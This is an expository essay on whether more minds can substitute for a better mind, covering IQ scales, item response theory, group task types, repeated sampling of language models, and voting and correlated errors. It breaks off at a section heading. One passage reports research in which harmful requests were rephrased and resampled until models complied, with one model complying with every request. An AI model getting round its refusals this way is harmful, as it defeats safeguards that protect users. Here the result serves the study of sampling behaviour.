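# Is intelligence isotropic? Whether more minds can replace a better mind on hard problems

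## What it would mean for intelligence to be isotropic

The isotropy of intelligence is the hypothesis that adding minds and improving one mind bring the same proportional gains on a problem, however hard the problem is. If the hypothesis is true, the number of people of average ability needed to match one exceptional person is the same for every problem, and an institute that cannot find a brilliant researcher can hire that many ordinary ones instead. If it is false, the number may rise as problems get harder, and for some problems no number may be enough.

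ZMacZ, a user of an online physics forum, asked in *Can Multiple 100 IQ Individuals Solve a 150 IQ Problem?* how many people with an IQ of 100 it would take to solve a problem that requires an IQ of 150, and added that ten of them surely do not make an IQ of 1,000. Most of the replies criticized IQ instead of answering. ZMacZ then observed that two people who have never grasped mathematics cannot solve a mathematics problem just by working together, but that if a problem has several components and different people grasp different ones, a group might solve it even though each member would fail alone.

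In physics, an isotropic material has the same properties in every direction. Wood is not isotropic because it splits easily along the grain and hardly at all across it. For intelligence, the directions are the ways of having more of it, such as adding more minds or using a better one. Psychologists and economists do not use the word in this sense. They study parts of the question under other names, such as group productivity or returns to research, so the evidence is spread across their fields.

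### Exchange and equal steps

Isotropy requires that a fixed number of less able minds do as well as one abler mind, however hard the problem is. If five people of one ability match a certain abler person on an easy problem, five must also match her on a hard one. In symbols, let R(n, a, d) be the result that n minds of ability a achieve on a problem of difficulty d. For any two abilities a and b, there must be a number k, the exchange rate, such that R(kn, a, d) = R(n, b, d) for every n and every d. The exchange rate may depend on the two abilities but not on the difficulty.

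The other claim is that raising a mind from average to somewhat above average improves results as much as an equal rise from excellent to superb.

Either claim can be true without the other. Suppose that each step up in ability doubles the pages a translator finishes in a day, from 5 to 10 to 20 to 40. Because pages add up, two translators at the same level always match someone a step higher, and four match someone two steps higher. More translators can fully replace a better one, but the steps are unequal, since the lowest adds 5 pages and the highest adds 20. Now suppose a quiz has 100 questions in order of difficulty, and each step in ability lets a person answer exactly one more. The steps are equal, but a thousand people at level 40 all answer the same 40 questions, so together they can't match one person at level 41.

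Isotropy is the claim that more minds can be exchanged for a better one. The ability gradient, which is how much results change with each step in ability, is a separate matter. It is steep when each step multiplies results, as it does for the translators. Evidence that the best people produce far more than the rest does not refute isotropy on its own, because the exchange rate might be high.

### Three directions of increase

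In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three directions in which intelligence could increase. He was describing intellects far beyond the human, but the distinction also applies to modest increases. A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind does, only much faster. At ten thousand times human speed, it would read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance far exceeds that of anything that exists now. It can be improved by adding members, improving them or organising them better. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter in kind. Bostrom compares this difference to the gap between humans and chimpanzees or elephants, which neither speed nor numbers fully explains.

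In *Superintelligence 5* (2014), her reading-group notes on the book, Katja Grace compared this with baking, where a better baker may bake a cake faster, bake more cakes, or bake better ones. She suggested imagining, for each task, a curve of performance against each kind of increase. A person who looks for a fact on the internet at ten times normal speed finds it ten times sooner, while ten people searching in parallel find it only a bit sooner than one. If intelligence were isotropic, the curves would coincide on task after task, but they differ even on this very simple one. Grace argued that a fast mind can generally do whatever a comparable group can, because the group has to split the task and spend effort communicating. The exception she saw was the variety of knowledge in a group, though a single fast mind might imitate even that by trying different approaches at different times. She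 could not draw a curve for quality, since it is not obvious what ten times the quality would be.

Bostrom holds that the three forms are interchangeable in indirect reach but not in direct reach. An intellect's direct reach covers the tasks it can carry out as it is, and its indirect reach also covers whatever it could do after first creating another form of intellect. All three forms have the same indirect reach because each could in time develop the others. Present-day humanity shares it too, provided that it eventually builds a superintelligence of any form, so having the same indirect reach implies little about what intellects can do now. The forms differ in direct reach because speed suits a long series of steps that must be done in order, while numbers suit work that splits into parts. Quality may be indispensable where everything in a problem depends on everything else and nobody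 can verify a partial solution on its own.

Bostrom uses the example of Proust, who wrote *In Search of Lost Time* alone in a cork-lined bedroom. He suggests that an office building full of hacks would probably not produce its equal, though one novel is weak evidence about problem-solving in general. The isotropy question is whether a crowd can solve a problem directly, so producing a genius who then solves it would not count as replacing a better mind.

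Adding more people can also add better minds without our noticing. Bostrom imagines MegaEarth, a planet with a million times our population. If a scientist of Einstein's rank appears once in every ten billion people, 700,000 of them live on MegaEarth at the same time. Its science would advance much faster than ours, but we couldn't use that to work out how many average minds can replace an Einstein, because MegaEarth also has many more Einsteins. To measure that exchange rate, we have to hold the ability of the added minds fixed.

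### Why nobody is twice as intelligent

We cannot use IQ to compare the gains from doubling the number of minds with the gains from doubling one mind's ability, because doubling an IQ score does not mean doubling ability. A test-maker ranks the raw scores of a reference group and maps the ranks onto a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. An IQ of 150 is therefore a rank, reached by roughly one person in 2,300. The zero point is arbitrary, so the ratio between two scores depends on the scale. If the convention were a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, people with IQs of 70 and 140 would score 300 and 767, and the ratio between their scores would be about 2.6 instead of 2, with no change in their ability. *Ratios and Meaningfulness in Measurement* gives a parallel from a statistics mailing list, about a weatherman who called a day of 40 °F twice as warm as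 one of 20 °F. That ratio does not hold in Celsius, where the colder day is below zero.

This mistake is easy to make. In the online discussion *How broad is the human cognitive spectrum*, one commenter placed the most able person alive 6.4 standard deviations above the average and took that to mean "a little over 2x", presumably by dividing an IQ of about 200 by 100.

Opinions differ on whether IQ points mark equal steps. The psychologist S. S. Stevens sorted scales by whether their numbers support names only, an order, equal intervals, or true ratios. The version of his table in *S. S. Stevens Revisited* lists raw scores among the scales that give only an order. It lists standard scores, the family to which IQ belongs, among the interval scales, but with a question mark. *Understanding IQ Scores* (2025), from the test company RIOT IQ, treats the intervals as equal but rejects the statement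 that a person with an IQ of 140 is twice as smart as one with an IQ of 70, because an IQ of zero would not mean a total absence of intelligence.

### Ability and difficulty on one scale

Chess has no natural unit of skill either, so its Elo rating system ties ratings to results. The difference between two players' ratings determines the stronger player's expected score. A lead of 200 points means about 0.76 points per game and a lead of 400 about 0.91, with a draw worth half a point. Adding 1,000 to every rating would change no predictions, so only the differences have a definite meaning, and a player rated 2,800 is not twice as good as one rated 1,400.

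Item response theory, a branch of test theory, puts a problem in the place of the opponent. Solvers have an ability and problems have a difficulty, both on one scale, and the gap between them fixes the chance of a solution. In the simplest logistic version that chance is

p = 1/(1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

Ability and difficulty are measured in logits. One more logit of ability multiplies the odds of success by e, about 2.72, and corresponds to roughly 174 points of chess rating. On a problem of difficulty 3, solvers of ability 0, 1, 2 and 3 have chances of success of 4.7%, 11.9%, 26.9% and 50%. Each step multiplies the odds by the same factor, but the three steps add about 7, 15 and 23 percentage points, so whether equal steps in ability bring equal gains depends on how gains are measured.

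The model assumes that p can be very small for a weak solver but never zero, which is optimistic. Someone who has never learned calculus may have no chance at a difficult integral. The integral would then be above that person's ceiling, the level of difficulty at which the chance of success is zero. ZMacZ raised this worry about people who never grasped mathematics. The single scale is also a simplification, because it ranks solvers in the same order on every problem, whereas real people are good at different things.

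A deeper objection goes back to Alfred Binet, who built the first intelligence scale with Théodore Simon. *Alfred Binet and the Concept of Heterogeneous Orders* (Michell, 2012) recounts that Binet wrote that his scale did not strictly measure intelligence, because intellectual qualities "are not superposable", meaning that we cannot lay them end to end like rods. His scale gave a ranking among "diverse intelligences". Lewis Terman, who adapted the test for American use, underlined the phrase in his copy and wrote "meaning?" beside it.

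Michell thinks the meaning is clear and the point correct. If three mathematics problems rise in difficulty, what a person needs to get from the easiest to the middle one differs in kind from what she needs to get from the middle one to the hardest. The problems therefore have an order but no distances between them, so "equal steps" refers to nothing. The successful fitting of item response models does not refute this argument, because skills that are only ordered, combined with occasional mistakes, could produce the same pattern of right and wrong answers.

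If Michell is right, the equal-steps claim no longer makes sense. The exchange claim still does, because it requires only counting people and telling whether they did as well as someone else. But it becomes less plausible. If each level of ability consists of different knowledge and strategies, there is little reason to expect one exchange rate to hold from easy problems to hard ones. The logit remains a convenient unit for predicting who solves which problems, and is best treated as only that.

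### How a task combines its workers

The value of an extra mind depends on the task as well as on the mind. The social psychologist Ivan Steiner developed a theory of this, beginning with *Models for inferring relationships between group size and potential group productivity* (1966). In his account, the task and the members' resources determine a group's potential, and poor coordination or flagging motivation makes the group fall short of it, a shortfall known as process loss. Steiner sorted tasks by how they combine members' contributions, and three of his types matter most here. The everyday examples come from Open Textbooks for Hong Kong's *The Importance of the Social Situation* (2016).

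In an additive task, members' contributions add up, as in a tug of war. In a disjunctive task, the best member determines what the group can achieve. For example, one puzzle asks whether a man makes money if he buys a horse for $50, sells it for $60, buys it back for $70 and sells it again for $80. The group needs only one member to see that he gained $20, if the others listen. In one study of this puzzle, only 80% of the groups that considered the right answer adopted it. In a conjunctive task, the weakest member sets the result, as when a hiking party moves at the pace of its slowest walker.

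The three tasks differ in how isotropic they are. On the rope, two people who each pull with a force of 50 units match one who pulls with 100, however heavy the opposing team is. On the hike, extra walkers of the same ability don't speed the party up, and each newcomer might turn out to be slow, while training the slowest walker helps immediately. On the puzzle, a newcomer helps only if they can see the answer. *Task performance*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Oregon, states that a group on a disjunctive task should match its best member, provided it recognises who that is.

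Even in rope pulling, only a group's potential force grows in proportion to its size. Ingham and colleagues (1974) cite a summary of Max Ringelmann's early rope-pulling study, in which members of groups of eight pulled at 49% of their average ability, so eight men did the work of about four.

Steiner's types are coarse, and many real tasks mix them. *The Task Space*, a study in *Management Science*, replaces such categories with 24 dimensions drawn from earlier classifications. In its experiment with 20 tasks, groups did anywhere from three times worse to 60% better than the best individual working alone. Such a wide spread makes a single exchange rate for all tasks implausible, but it doesn't show whether the rate stays constant within one kind of task as the difficulty rises.

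### Hard problems

A hard problem is one that most people who try it fail to solve, which means that its difficulty lies above their ability on the ability scale. Hardness therefore depends on the population, so an integral that nearly every schoolchild fails to solve can be routine for engineers. Problems can be hard even for very able populations. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* reports that in one Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students in North America, a third of the people scored nothing while someone scored 100.

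Proportional gains are easy to find on additive tasks because partial work counts. If a clerk checks half as many invoices as a colleague, two such clerks can replace the colleague, however large the pile. On the Putnam, however, the scores of all the entrants who got zero still add up to zero. Some of them might have solved a problem with another try or by working with others, but we can't tell that from adding up their scores.

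Many hard problems are closer to the horse puzzle than to the invoices. Somebody has to see the answer, because partial answers from people who don't see it do not reliably add up to a whole one. *Group size* (Jorgensen, 1973), a dissertation that tested Steiner's model, gives a group's potential on such a task as the chance that at least one member can solve it alone. If a share q of the population cannot solve it, that chance is 1 − qⁿ for a group of n. Each added member raises the chance by less than the one before. If nobody in the population can solve the problem, q is 1 and the group's potential is zero at every size. If q is close to 1, the value of another average mind depends on how small its own chance of success is, and on whether it would fail for the same reason as everyone else.

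## Many independent attempts at one problem

The formula for a group's potential on a puzzle, 1 − qⁿ, also covers solvers who succeed only some of the time. If N people work independently and each has the same chance p of solving the problem, each fails with chance 1 − p, and the chance that somebody succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^N

Lorge and Solomon (1955), in *Two Models of Group Behavior in the Solution of Eureka-Type Problems*, used this formula to reinterpret a well-known experiment by the psychologist Marjorie Shaw. Shaw gave three puzzles to 21 students working alone and to five groups of four. The groups did far better, and she credited the interaction among their members. Three of the 21 individuals (14%) solved a puzzle about ferrying jealous husbands and their wives across a river. At that rate, at least one of four people working separately should solve it 46% of the time. Three of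 the five groups solved it, a difference that chance could easily explain. For the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving stacked discs, the formula gives 33%, and two of the five groups succeeded.

The missionaries and cannibals puzzle did not fit the model of independent attempts. None of the 21 individuals solved it, but three of the five groups did. Lorge and Solomon also tried a model in which a puzzle has two stages and different members can solve each stage. To make this model fit the puzzle, they had to assume that a fifth of individuals could solve the whole thing alone. Five groups are too few to settle much, but the data show that a group can look better than an individual just because it has four people trying instead of one.

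### What N solvers are worth

When Np is well below 1, the formula is close to Np, so ten people have about ten times the chance of one. If an average solver has a 1 in 1,000 chance and an expert has a 1 in 50 chance, about twenty average solvers together match the expert. The exchange rate on hard problems is therefore roughly the ratio of the expert's chance to the average solver's, and intelligence is isotropic only if this ratio stays the same as problems get harder.

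In the logistic model it does. Let x be the gap between a problem's difficulty and a solver's ability, in logits. One solver's odds of success are e^(−x), and the chance of failure is 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The odds that at least one of N solvers succeeds are therefore

(1 + e^(−x))^N − 1 ≈ N e^(−x) = e^(−(x − ln N))

These are the odds of a single solver whose gap is smaller by ln N. So N solvers do about as well as one solver with ln N more logits of ability, which is 2.3 logits for ten solvers, 4.6 for a hundred and 13.8 for a million.

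The approximation is less accurate when the group's chance of success is large. For an even chance, the group needs N = ln 2 / −ln(1 − p) solvers, or about 0.69/p. With a gap of 5 logits, p is 0.67% and the group needs about 103 solvers. With a gap of 10 logits, p is about 1 in 22,000 and it needs about 15,300. A single solver with no gap has an even chance, so these are also the numbers of solvers needed to replace someone who is 5 or 10 logits better, on a problem that the better person solves half the time. On much harder problems, the numbers rise but level off at e⁵ ≈ 148 and e¹⁰ ≈ 22,000.

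### The shape of the tail

The model above is equivalent to assuming that a solver's performance varies from attempt to attempt around their ability, following a logistic curve, and that an attempt succeeds when performance reaches the problem's difficulty. If performance follows a normal curve instead, very good attempts are much rarer. An even chance of success then requires about 510 solvers when the gap between difficulty and ability is 3 standard deviations, 2.4 million when it is 5, and 700 million when it is 6. These are standard deviations of one solver's attempts, not of IQ in the population. With a logistic curve of the same standard deviation, a gap of 5 would require only about 6,000 solvers.

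The difference matters for isotropy. The table shows how many solvers it takes to match one person who is one standard deviation better.

| Difficulty, in standard deviations above the weaker solvers | Logistic curve | Normal curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 6.1 | 17 |
| 5 | 6.1 | 110 |
| 6 | 6.1 | 291 |

As problems get harder, the number of people needed to match one person with a modest advantage in ability levels off at about six under the logistic curve, but keeps rising into the hundreds under the normal curve. Yet the success rates the two curves predict never differ by more than about 2.3 percentage points, so it is hard to determine which curve is right from results on moderately hard problems.

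In the extreme case, a problem is above every solver's ceiling, so each one's chance of success, p, is zero and adding more solvers doesn't help. For example, people who can't read Japanese won't translate a Japanese poem, however many of them try, but one person who can read it could.

We could avoid choosing a curve by defining difficulty in terms of attempts. *DecompRL* (2026), a paper on code generation, treats a problem's difficulty as −log p, where p is the chance that one attempt succeeds. This is the logarithm of the expected number of attempts, so on that scale N attempts are worth ln N by definition. Only experiments can show whether a better solver lowers the difficulty of easy and hard problems by the same amount.

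The formula also holds only if the attempts are independent and somebody recognises a correct answer. Independence is doubtful for people who learned the same methods from the same teachers.

### Ten thousand attempts by the same model

Nobody can test the formula properly on people, because a person who tries a problem twice remembers the first try, and two people never have quite the same ability. But a researcher can run the same AI language model on the same problem thousands of times. Each run starts with no memory of earlier ones, and the answers can differ because the model chooses each word partly at random.

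Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, gave language models up to 10,000 attempts per problem on school mathematics, competition programming and formal proofs, and up to 250 attempts on repairing real software. They measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one attempt is right. On the software repairs, coverage rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. The best system of the time solved 43% with one attempt. Pythia-160M, a tiny model even then, went from 0.27% to 57% on the MATH set of mathematics problems, and Gemma-2B went from 0.02% to 7.1% on competition programming. The models are weak by 2026 standards, but that doesn't matter much here, since the question is how many attempts replace a better model.

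One of their findings favours isotropy. When they plotted coverage against the logarithm of the number of attempts, models of the same family gave curves of about the same shape, shifted sideways. The shift means that the smaller model needs a fixed multiple of the larger model's attempts to reach any given coverage, which amounts to a constant exchange rate. But the curves average over all the problems in a set, and the similarity is approximate. The Pythia models were also an exception on competition programming, where all eight, from the smallest to one about 170 times its size, solved none of the problems in 10,000 attempts each.

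Under the formula, the chance of continued failure on any one problem shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts, but the average failure rate across a set of problems falls much more slowly, often following a power law. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explained this difference. The easy problems are solved early, and the ones that remain have tiny p. For example, suppose that a set contains problems with values of p spread evenly from 0 to 1. After k attempts the unsolved share is 1/(k + 1), so 10% of the problems remain after 9 attempts and 1% after 99. On a single problem with p = 0.5, the chance of nine failures in a row is only 0.2%.

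More exactly, they proved that the unsolved share falls as k^(−b) when the density of problems near p = 0 behaves like p^(b−1), and, under mild conditions, only then. If b were 0.3, ten times as many attempts would only halve the unsolved share. They checked this account on 128 MATH problems and 159 harmful requests, which researchers had put to several models repeatedly, in varied forms, until the models complied. The failure rate on individual problems and requests did fall exponentially. One model, Llama 3 8B, complied with every request within the allowed number of attempts. It had no tail of very hard cases, and its average failure rate fell faster than any power law.

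So an average success rate poorly predicts what many attempts can do. If half the problems in a set have p = 0.2 and the other half have p = 0, the average is 0.1. With p = 0.1, the formula predicts 88% coverage after 20 attempts, but the true figure is 49%, and it can never pass 50%. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, proved that coverage always falls short of the formula when p varies, and that it approaches the share of problems the model has some chance of solving. *MOOSE-Star* (2026) describes a case from scientific discovery in which brute-force sampling levelled off even though single attempts had a reasonable average success rate.

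It is hard to know whether an unsolved problem lies above a ceiling or just has a very small chance p of being solved on each attempt. After ten thousand failures in a row, p is unlikely to be above about 3 in 10,000, but it could still be 1 in a million or zero. Testing more problems doesn't help. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) shows that n attempts per problem determine only n moments of the distribution of p, however many problems there are. Any forecast for more than n attempts therefore depends partly on the curve the forecaster assumes.

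Some models that score near zero do have relevant ability. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) gave small models parts of a worked solution, and models that scored near zero unaided improved smoothly as the hints grew. In another kind of hint, a stronger model that had seen the solution influenced the small models' choice of each word. From scores with these hints, they forecast the unaided score of a model trained with a thousand times more compute to within 3 percentage points. The small models evidently differed in how close they were to succeeding, even though their unaided scores were all near zero.

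### Recognising the right answer

If nobody can tell which of N answers is right and the group picks one at random, its chance of success is p, the same as for one person, so the formula's gain disappears.

If the checker is imperfect, a group gets only part of the benefit of making many attempts, and less of it on harder problems. Suppose each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right, and the checker accepts every right answer but also 1 in 100 wrong ones. A million attempts then produce about 100 right answers and 10,000 wrong ones that pass the check, so an accepted answer has about a 1% chance of being right. Making ten million attempts doesn't change that chance. When right answers are rarer, the group needs a better checker, and at some point that checker may have to be a better mind.

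Proof checkers and software tests can check some kinds of work almost perfectly. Ordinary mathematics problems have no such check, so Brown and colleagues tried taking the most common answer and using a second model to score the answers. When they increased Llama-3-8B's attempts at each MATH problem from 100 to 10,000, coverage (the share of problems with at least one correct answer) rose from 82.9% to 98.4%, but the accuracy of the best selection method rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%. At 10,000 attempts, that method failed to select an available correct answer for more than half the problems.

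Bay and Yearick explain why voting stops improving accuracy as attempts are added. If 5% of attempts give the right answer and 30% give the same wrong answer, a hundred attempts will include at least one right answer with 99.4% probability, but the wrong answer will still win the vote. More attempts make this outcome more certain, so accuracy on such problems gets worse.

### Extra attempts or a larger model

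The most direct test of isotropy is to compare extra attempts by a weaker solver with a stronger solver at several levels of difficulty. Snell, Lee and colleagues did this on MATH in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024). They ran a version of Google's PaLM 2 model 2,048 times on each of 500 questions and sorted the questions into five equal groups by how often it succeeded. Then they had the model make many attempts, either separately or by revising earlier ones, and used a second trained model to choose among the results. They compared this with a model about 14 times larger that answered once.

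They gave the smaller and larger models the same total computing, including training. Since the larger model takes more computing both to train and to run, the number of attempts the smaller one could make depended on how much use a model would get after training. By their formula, the smaller model could use about 260 times its normal computing per question if use was light, but only about 16 times if use was heavy. On easy and medium questions, extra attempts generally beat the larger model, at least when use was light. On hard questions, the larger model was usually better. On the hardest fifth, searches with up to 256 answers made almost no progress. They concluded that computing used for training and computing used for answering questions are not exchangeable one for one.

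This is evidence against a constant exchange rate, with two reservations. The learned judge made mistakes, so some failures on hard questions may have happened because it didn't recognise a correct answer. And the hard questions were defined as those that were hard for the smaller model, which favours any other model with different weaknesses.

Many attempts by a smaller model can beat a larger model when the smaller one has a fair chance of solving the problem. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports that a model with 1 billion parameters outscored one with 405 billion on MATH-500, after the researchers fitted the search method to the model, the judge and the difficulty of the problems. Brown and colleagues found that, with equal computing, Llama-3-8B always solved more MATH problems in at least one attempt than the 70B version did. On competition programming, which was harder for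 both, the 70B version almost always did better.

More recent models show a similar pattern. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) compares small models with GLM-5.2, one of the strongest models with published weights, on automatically tested tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a computer. On an easier set of 100 tasks, the small model Tmax-9B solved 84.0% in at least one of 32 attempts, while GLM-5.2 solved 72.8% in a single attempt. On a harder set of 89 tasks, the figures were 61.8% and 62.3%. Tmax-9B therefore needed fewer than 32 attempts to match GLM-5.2 on the easier set and about 32 on the harder one. The sets differ in content as well as difficulty, so this is only suggestive evidence that harder tasks require more attempts.

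The gap between the two models was much larger on some tasks. On one, Qwen3.5-9B failed all 32 times and GLM-5.2 succeeded 26 times. Qwen3.5-9B's estimate of its own chance of success, given beforehand, was 88%. The small model may still be able to solve this task, since 32 failures are compatible with a success rate of several percent, but the exchange rate on it is far from the average.

These comparisons assume that the automatic test picks out the successful attempt. Suvarna and colleagues also had models choose from written records of the attempts, without running any tests. Qwen3.5-9B made 32 attempts at each task in the easier set, and at least one succeeded on 85.0% of tasks. When the same model chose among them, it picked a successful attempt on 54.2% of tasks. GLM-5.2 picked one on 64.6%, but it solved 72.8% of the tasks when it attempted each once itself, so in this case it was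 better to have the stronger model do the tasks than judge the weaker model's attempts.

### Better at one attempt, worse at many

So far, a better solver has meant one with a higher chance of solving each problem. In practice, a solver can improve on average while becoming unable to solve some problems, and then no exchange rate between more attempts and a better solver describes the change.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this in models trained by reinforcement learning, where a program checks a model's answers and training makes whatever led to success more likely. They compared trained models with their base models on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva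 set, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In another run, training raised success on a single attempt from 26.1% to 42.5% but lowered coverage at 256 attempts.

Lucky guesses could have produced this result, since faulty reasoning can still lead to a correct mathematics answer. To check, the researchers read the models' reasoning on the hardest problems they had solved in a set of school mathematics. The base model had solved 25 of these and had at least one valid line of reasoning for 24. The trained model had also solved 25, with valid reasoning for 23. The results were similar in programming, where guessing a correct answer is nearly impossible.

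Suppose a solver has two methods, A and B. Method A solves 90 of 100 problems and B solves the other 10. If the solver picks between them by tossing a coin, it solves 50% of the problems in one attempt and practically all of them within 20. Training it to use A 99% of the time raises its success rate on one attempt to 89%, but it then solves only about 92% of the problems within 20 attempts, so twenty copies of the untrained solver would solve more problems than twenty copies of the trained one.

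Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, turned this idea into a theorem. If every method is the only way to solve some problem, any shift in the mix of methods that raises average single-attempt success must lower the chance of solving at least one problem. If the base model's hardest problems also depend only on methods with below-average success, the base model must overtake the trained model given enough attempts. The exception is a method at least as good as the others on every problem, which can become more common without lowering the chance of solving any problem. The loss therefore depends on how specialised the methods are and is not a general law of learning. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) places the losses mainly on problems the base model rarely solves, where training can settle on a wrong approach before a correct one has turned up.

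Other researchers argue that reinforcement learning can extend the range of problems a model can solve. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) cite earlier work in which longer and carefully controlled training did this. They also identify an obstacle in the usual method, which rewards an attempt for being better than the average of a group of attempts at the same problem. If every attempt fails, they all equal the average, and the model learns nothing from the problem.

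Their remedy was to use 256 attempts per problem to find those at the edge of a model's reach, then show the model a teacher's worked solutions to about twenty of them before each round of ordinary training. Across five models and three sets of mathematics problems, this raised coverage at 256 attempts by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary training changed it by −0.5. Yue and colleagues had found that a model trained on the written reasoning of a stronger one also had higher coverage than the base model at every number of attempts. In both cases, part of the improvement came from outside solutions that the model's own attempts had rarely or never produced.

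## Pooling judgments by averaging and voting

Repeated attempts help only if somebody can recognise the right answer among them. Jurors, doctors who disagree about a diagnosis and economists forecasting inflation usually can't check which answer is right when they have to decide. They can still combine their answers, by voting if they face a choice and by averaging if they are estimating a number. Combining works because people's errors partly cancel, so its value depends on whether they err in different ways.

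### Condorcet's theorem

The French mathematician Condorcet published the basic result about voting in 1785. A group chooses between two options by majority vote, and each member is right with the same probability p, independently of the others. If p is above one half, the chance that the majority is right rises with the size of the group and approaches certainty. If p is below one half, it falls towards zero. (The sizes have to be odd, to avoid ties.)

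In a group of three, the majority is right if all three members are right or exactly two are, which has probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p). For p = 0.6 that is 0.216 + 0.432, or 64.8%. Larger groups work in the same way:

| Members | Majority right, if each member is right 60% of the time | Majority right, if each member is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 64.8% | 35.2% |
| 11 | 75.3% | 24.7% |
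| 101 | 98% | 2% |

Adding voters only makes the more common opinion more likely to win, whether or not it is true. The same holds for votes among one model's repeated answers.

The table also shows how many weaker voters it takes to match one specialist. If she is right 75% of the time, it takes about 11 voters who are right 60% of the time. If the questions get harder for everyone except her, it takes about 45 voters who are right 55% of the time, or about 1,140 who are right 51% of the time. At 50%, no number is enough. When voters are right only slightly more than half the time, halving their advantage over guessing roughly quadruples the number needed. That number would stay constant only if harder questions reduced the specialist's advantage over guessing in the same proportion as the voters'.

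All this assumes independence, which secret ballots alone don't guarantee. They stop voters from influencing one another, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains, jurors also hear the same witnesses, share a language and concepts, and sit in the same hot room. If one juror gets the verdict wrong, the evidence was probably misleading, so the others probably got it wrong too.

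Sorting cases by everything the jurors have in common, so that only independent errors remain within each category, doesn't rescue the theorem. Some categories will consist of cases with misleading evidence, where most jurors are wrong. Suppose people are right 90% of the time on half of all questions and 30% of the time on the other half. On average they are right 60% of the time, like the better voters in the table. But the majority vote of a large group will be right on nearly all of the first half and wrong on nearly all of the second, so it will be right only about 50% of the time, less often than a single voter.

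The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy proposes a weaker assumption to avoid this. For any margin, p must be above one half by that margin at least as often as it is below one half by that margin. Larger groups are then at least as reliable as smaller ones, but they need not approach certainty. My example with 90% and 30% violates this assumption, and how often real questions violate it is an empirical matter.

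### The effective number of minds

For averages, we can calculate how much shared error costs. Suppose n people each estimate a number, over many questions. Their errors average zero, each person's errors have variance σ², and the errors of any two people have correlation ρ. The variance of the group's average error is then

(1/n²)[nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] = σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n

The first term in the square brackets comes from each person's own errors and the second from the n(n − 1) ordered pairs of people. If m people had fully independent errors, the variance of their average would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of minds:

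m = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

As n grows, m approaches 1/ρ and never passes it.

| Correlation between errors | 10 people count as | 100 people count as | No crowd counts as more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | no limit |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a study of AI forecasts, cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for the correlation between human forecasters' errors. That would limit a crowd of any size to the equivalent of about three to ten independent forecasters.

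Shared errors are a serious problem for isotropy, because they can prevent a crowd of any size from matching one person whose advantage looks modest. Suppose ρ = 0.2. If her typical error is 60% of an ordinary estimator's, it takes 5 ordinary estimators to match her. At 50% it takes 16, and at 45% it takes 320. At 44% no crowd can match her, because the crowd's typical error never falls below √0.2, or about 44.7%, of a member's. If errors were independent, about 3, 4 and 5 people would be enough in the first three cases.

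### Why diversity is not free

The social scientist Scott Page, who also worked with Lu Hong on a model of diverse teams, popularised an identity that seems to offer a way out. For the average of any set of estimates,

crowd error = average individual error − diversity

Crowd error equals average individual error minus diversity. Crowd error is the squared error of the average estimate, average individual error is the mean of the members' squared errors, and diversity is the mean squared difference between the estimates and their average. To prove this, we can write each person's error as the difference between their estimate and the average estimate, plus the average estimate's error. Squaring this sum and taking the mean across members gives the result, because differences from an average sum to zero and the cross terms therefore vanish.

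For example, three people guess that a 100-kilogram pig weighs 80, 110 and 125 kilograms. Their squared errors are 400, 100 and 625, with a mean of 375. Their average guess is 105, so the crowd's squared error is 25. The squared distances of the guesses from 105 are 625, 25 and 400, with a mean of 350, and 375 − 350 = 25.

Since diversity can't be negative, the average guess is never worse than the typical member by this measure, a guarantee that majority votes lack. But the identity doesn't imply that adding diversity reduces the crowd's error by the same amount, because changing a guess usually changes both diversity and average individual error. Suppose all three people guess 110. Diversity is zero, and the crowd error is 100. Now let one of them guess 80 and another 140. Diversity rises from 0 to 600, but average individual error rises from 100 to 700, so the crowd error is still 100.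 A more varied crowd does better only if any increase in average individual error is smaller than the increase in diversity.

The same trade-off appears in yes-or-no judgments. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied pairs of AI models that judge whether claims are true. If the two models wrongly accept false claims with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the chance that both accept the same false claim is

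p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two judges are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.4, both are wrong 4.6% of the time. Replacing the second judge with one who is wrong 25% of the time raises this to 5.1%, even if the correlation falls to 0.2.

In the experiments with 15 models, pairing models from different developers' families instead of the same family lowered the correlation under both methods of reading the models' internal states. With one method, the correlation fell from 0.36 to 0.26, and shared acceptance of false claims fell slightly, from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but shared acceptance rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

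### Small crowds of good judges

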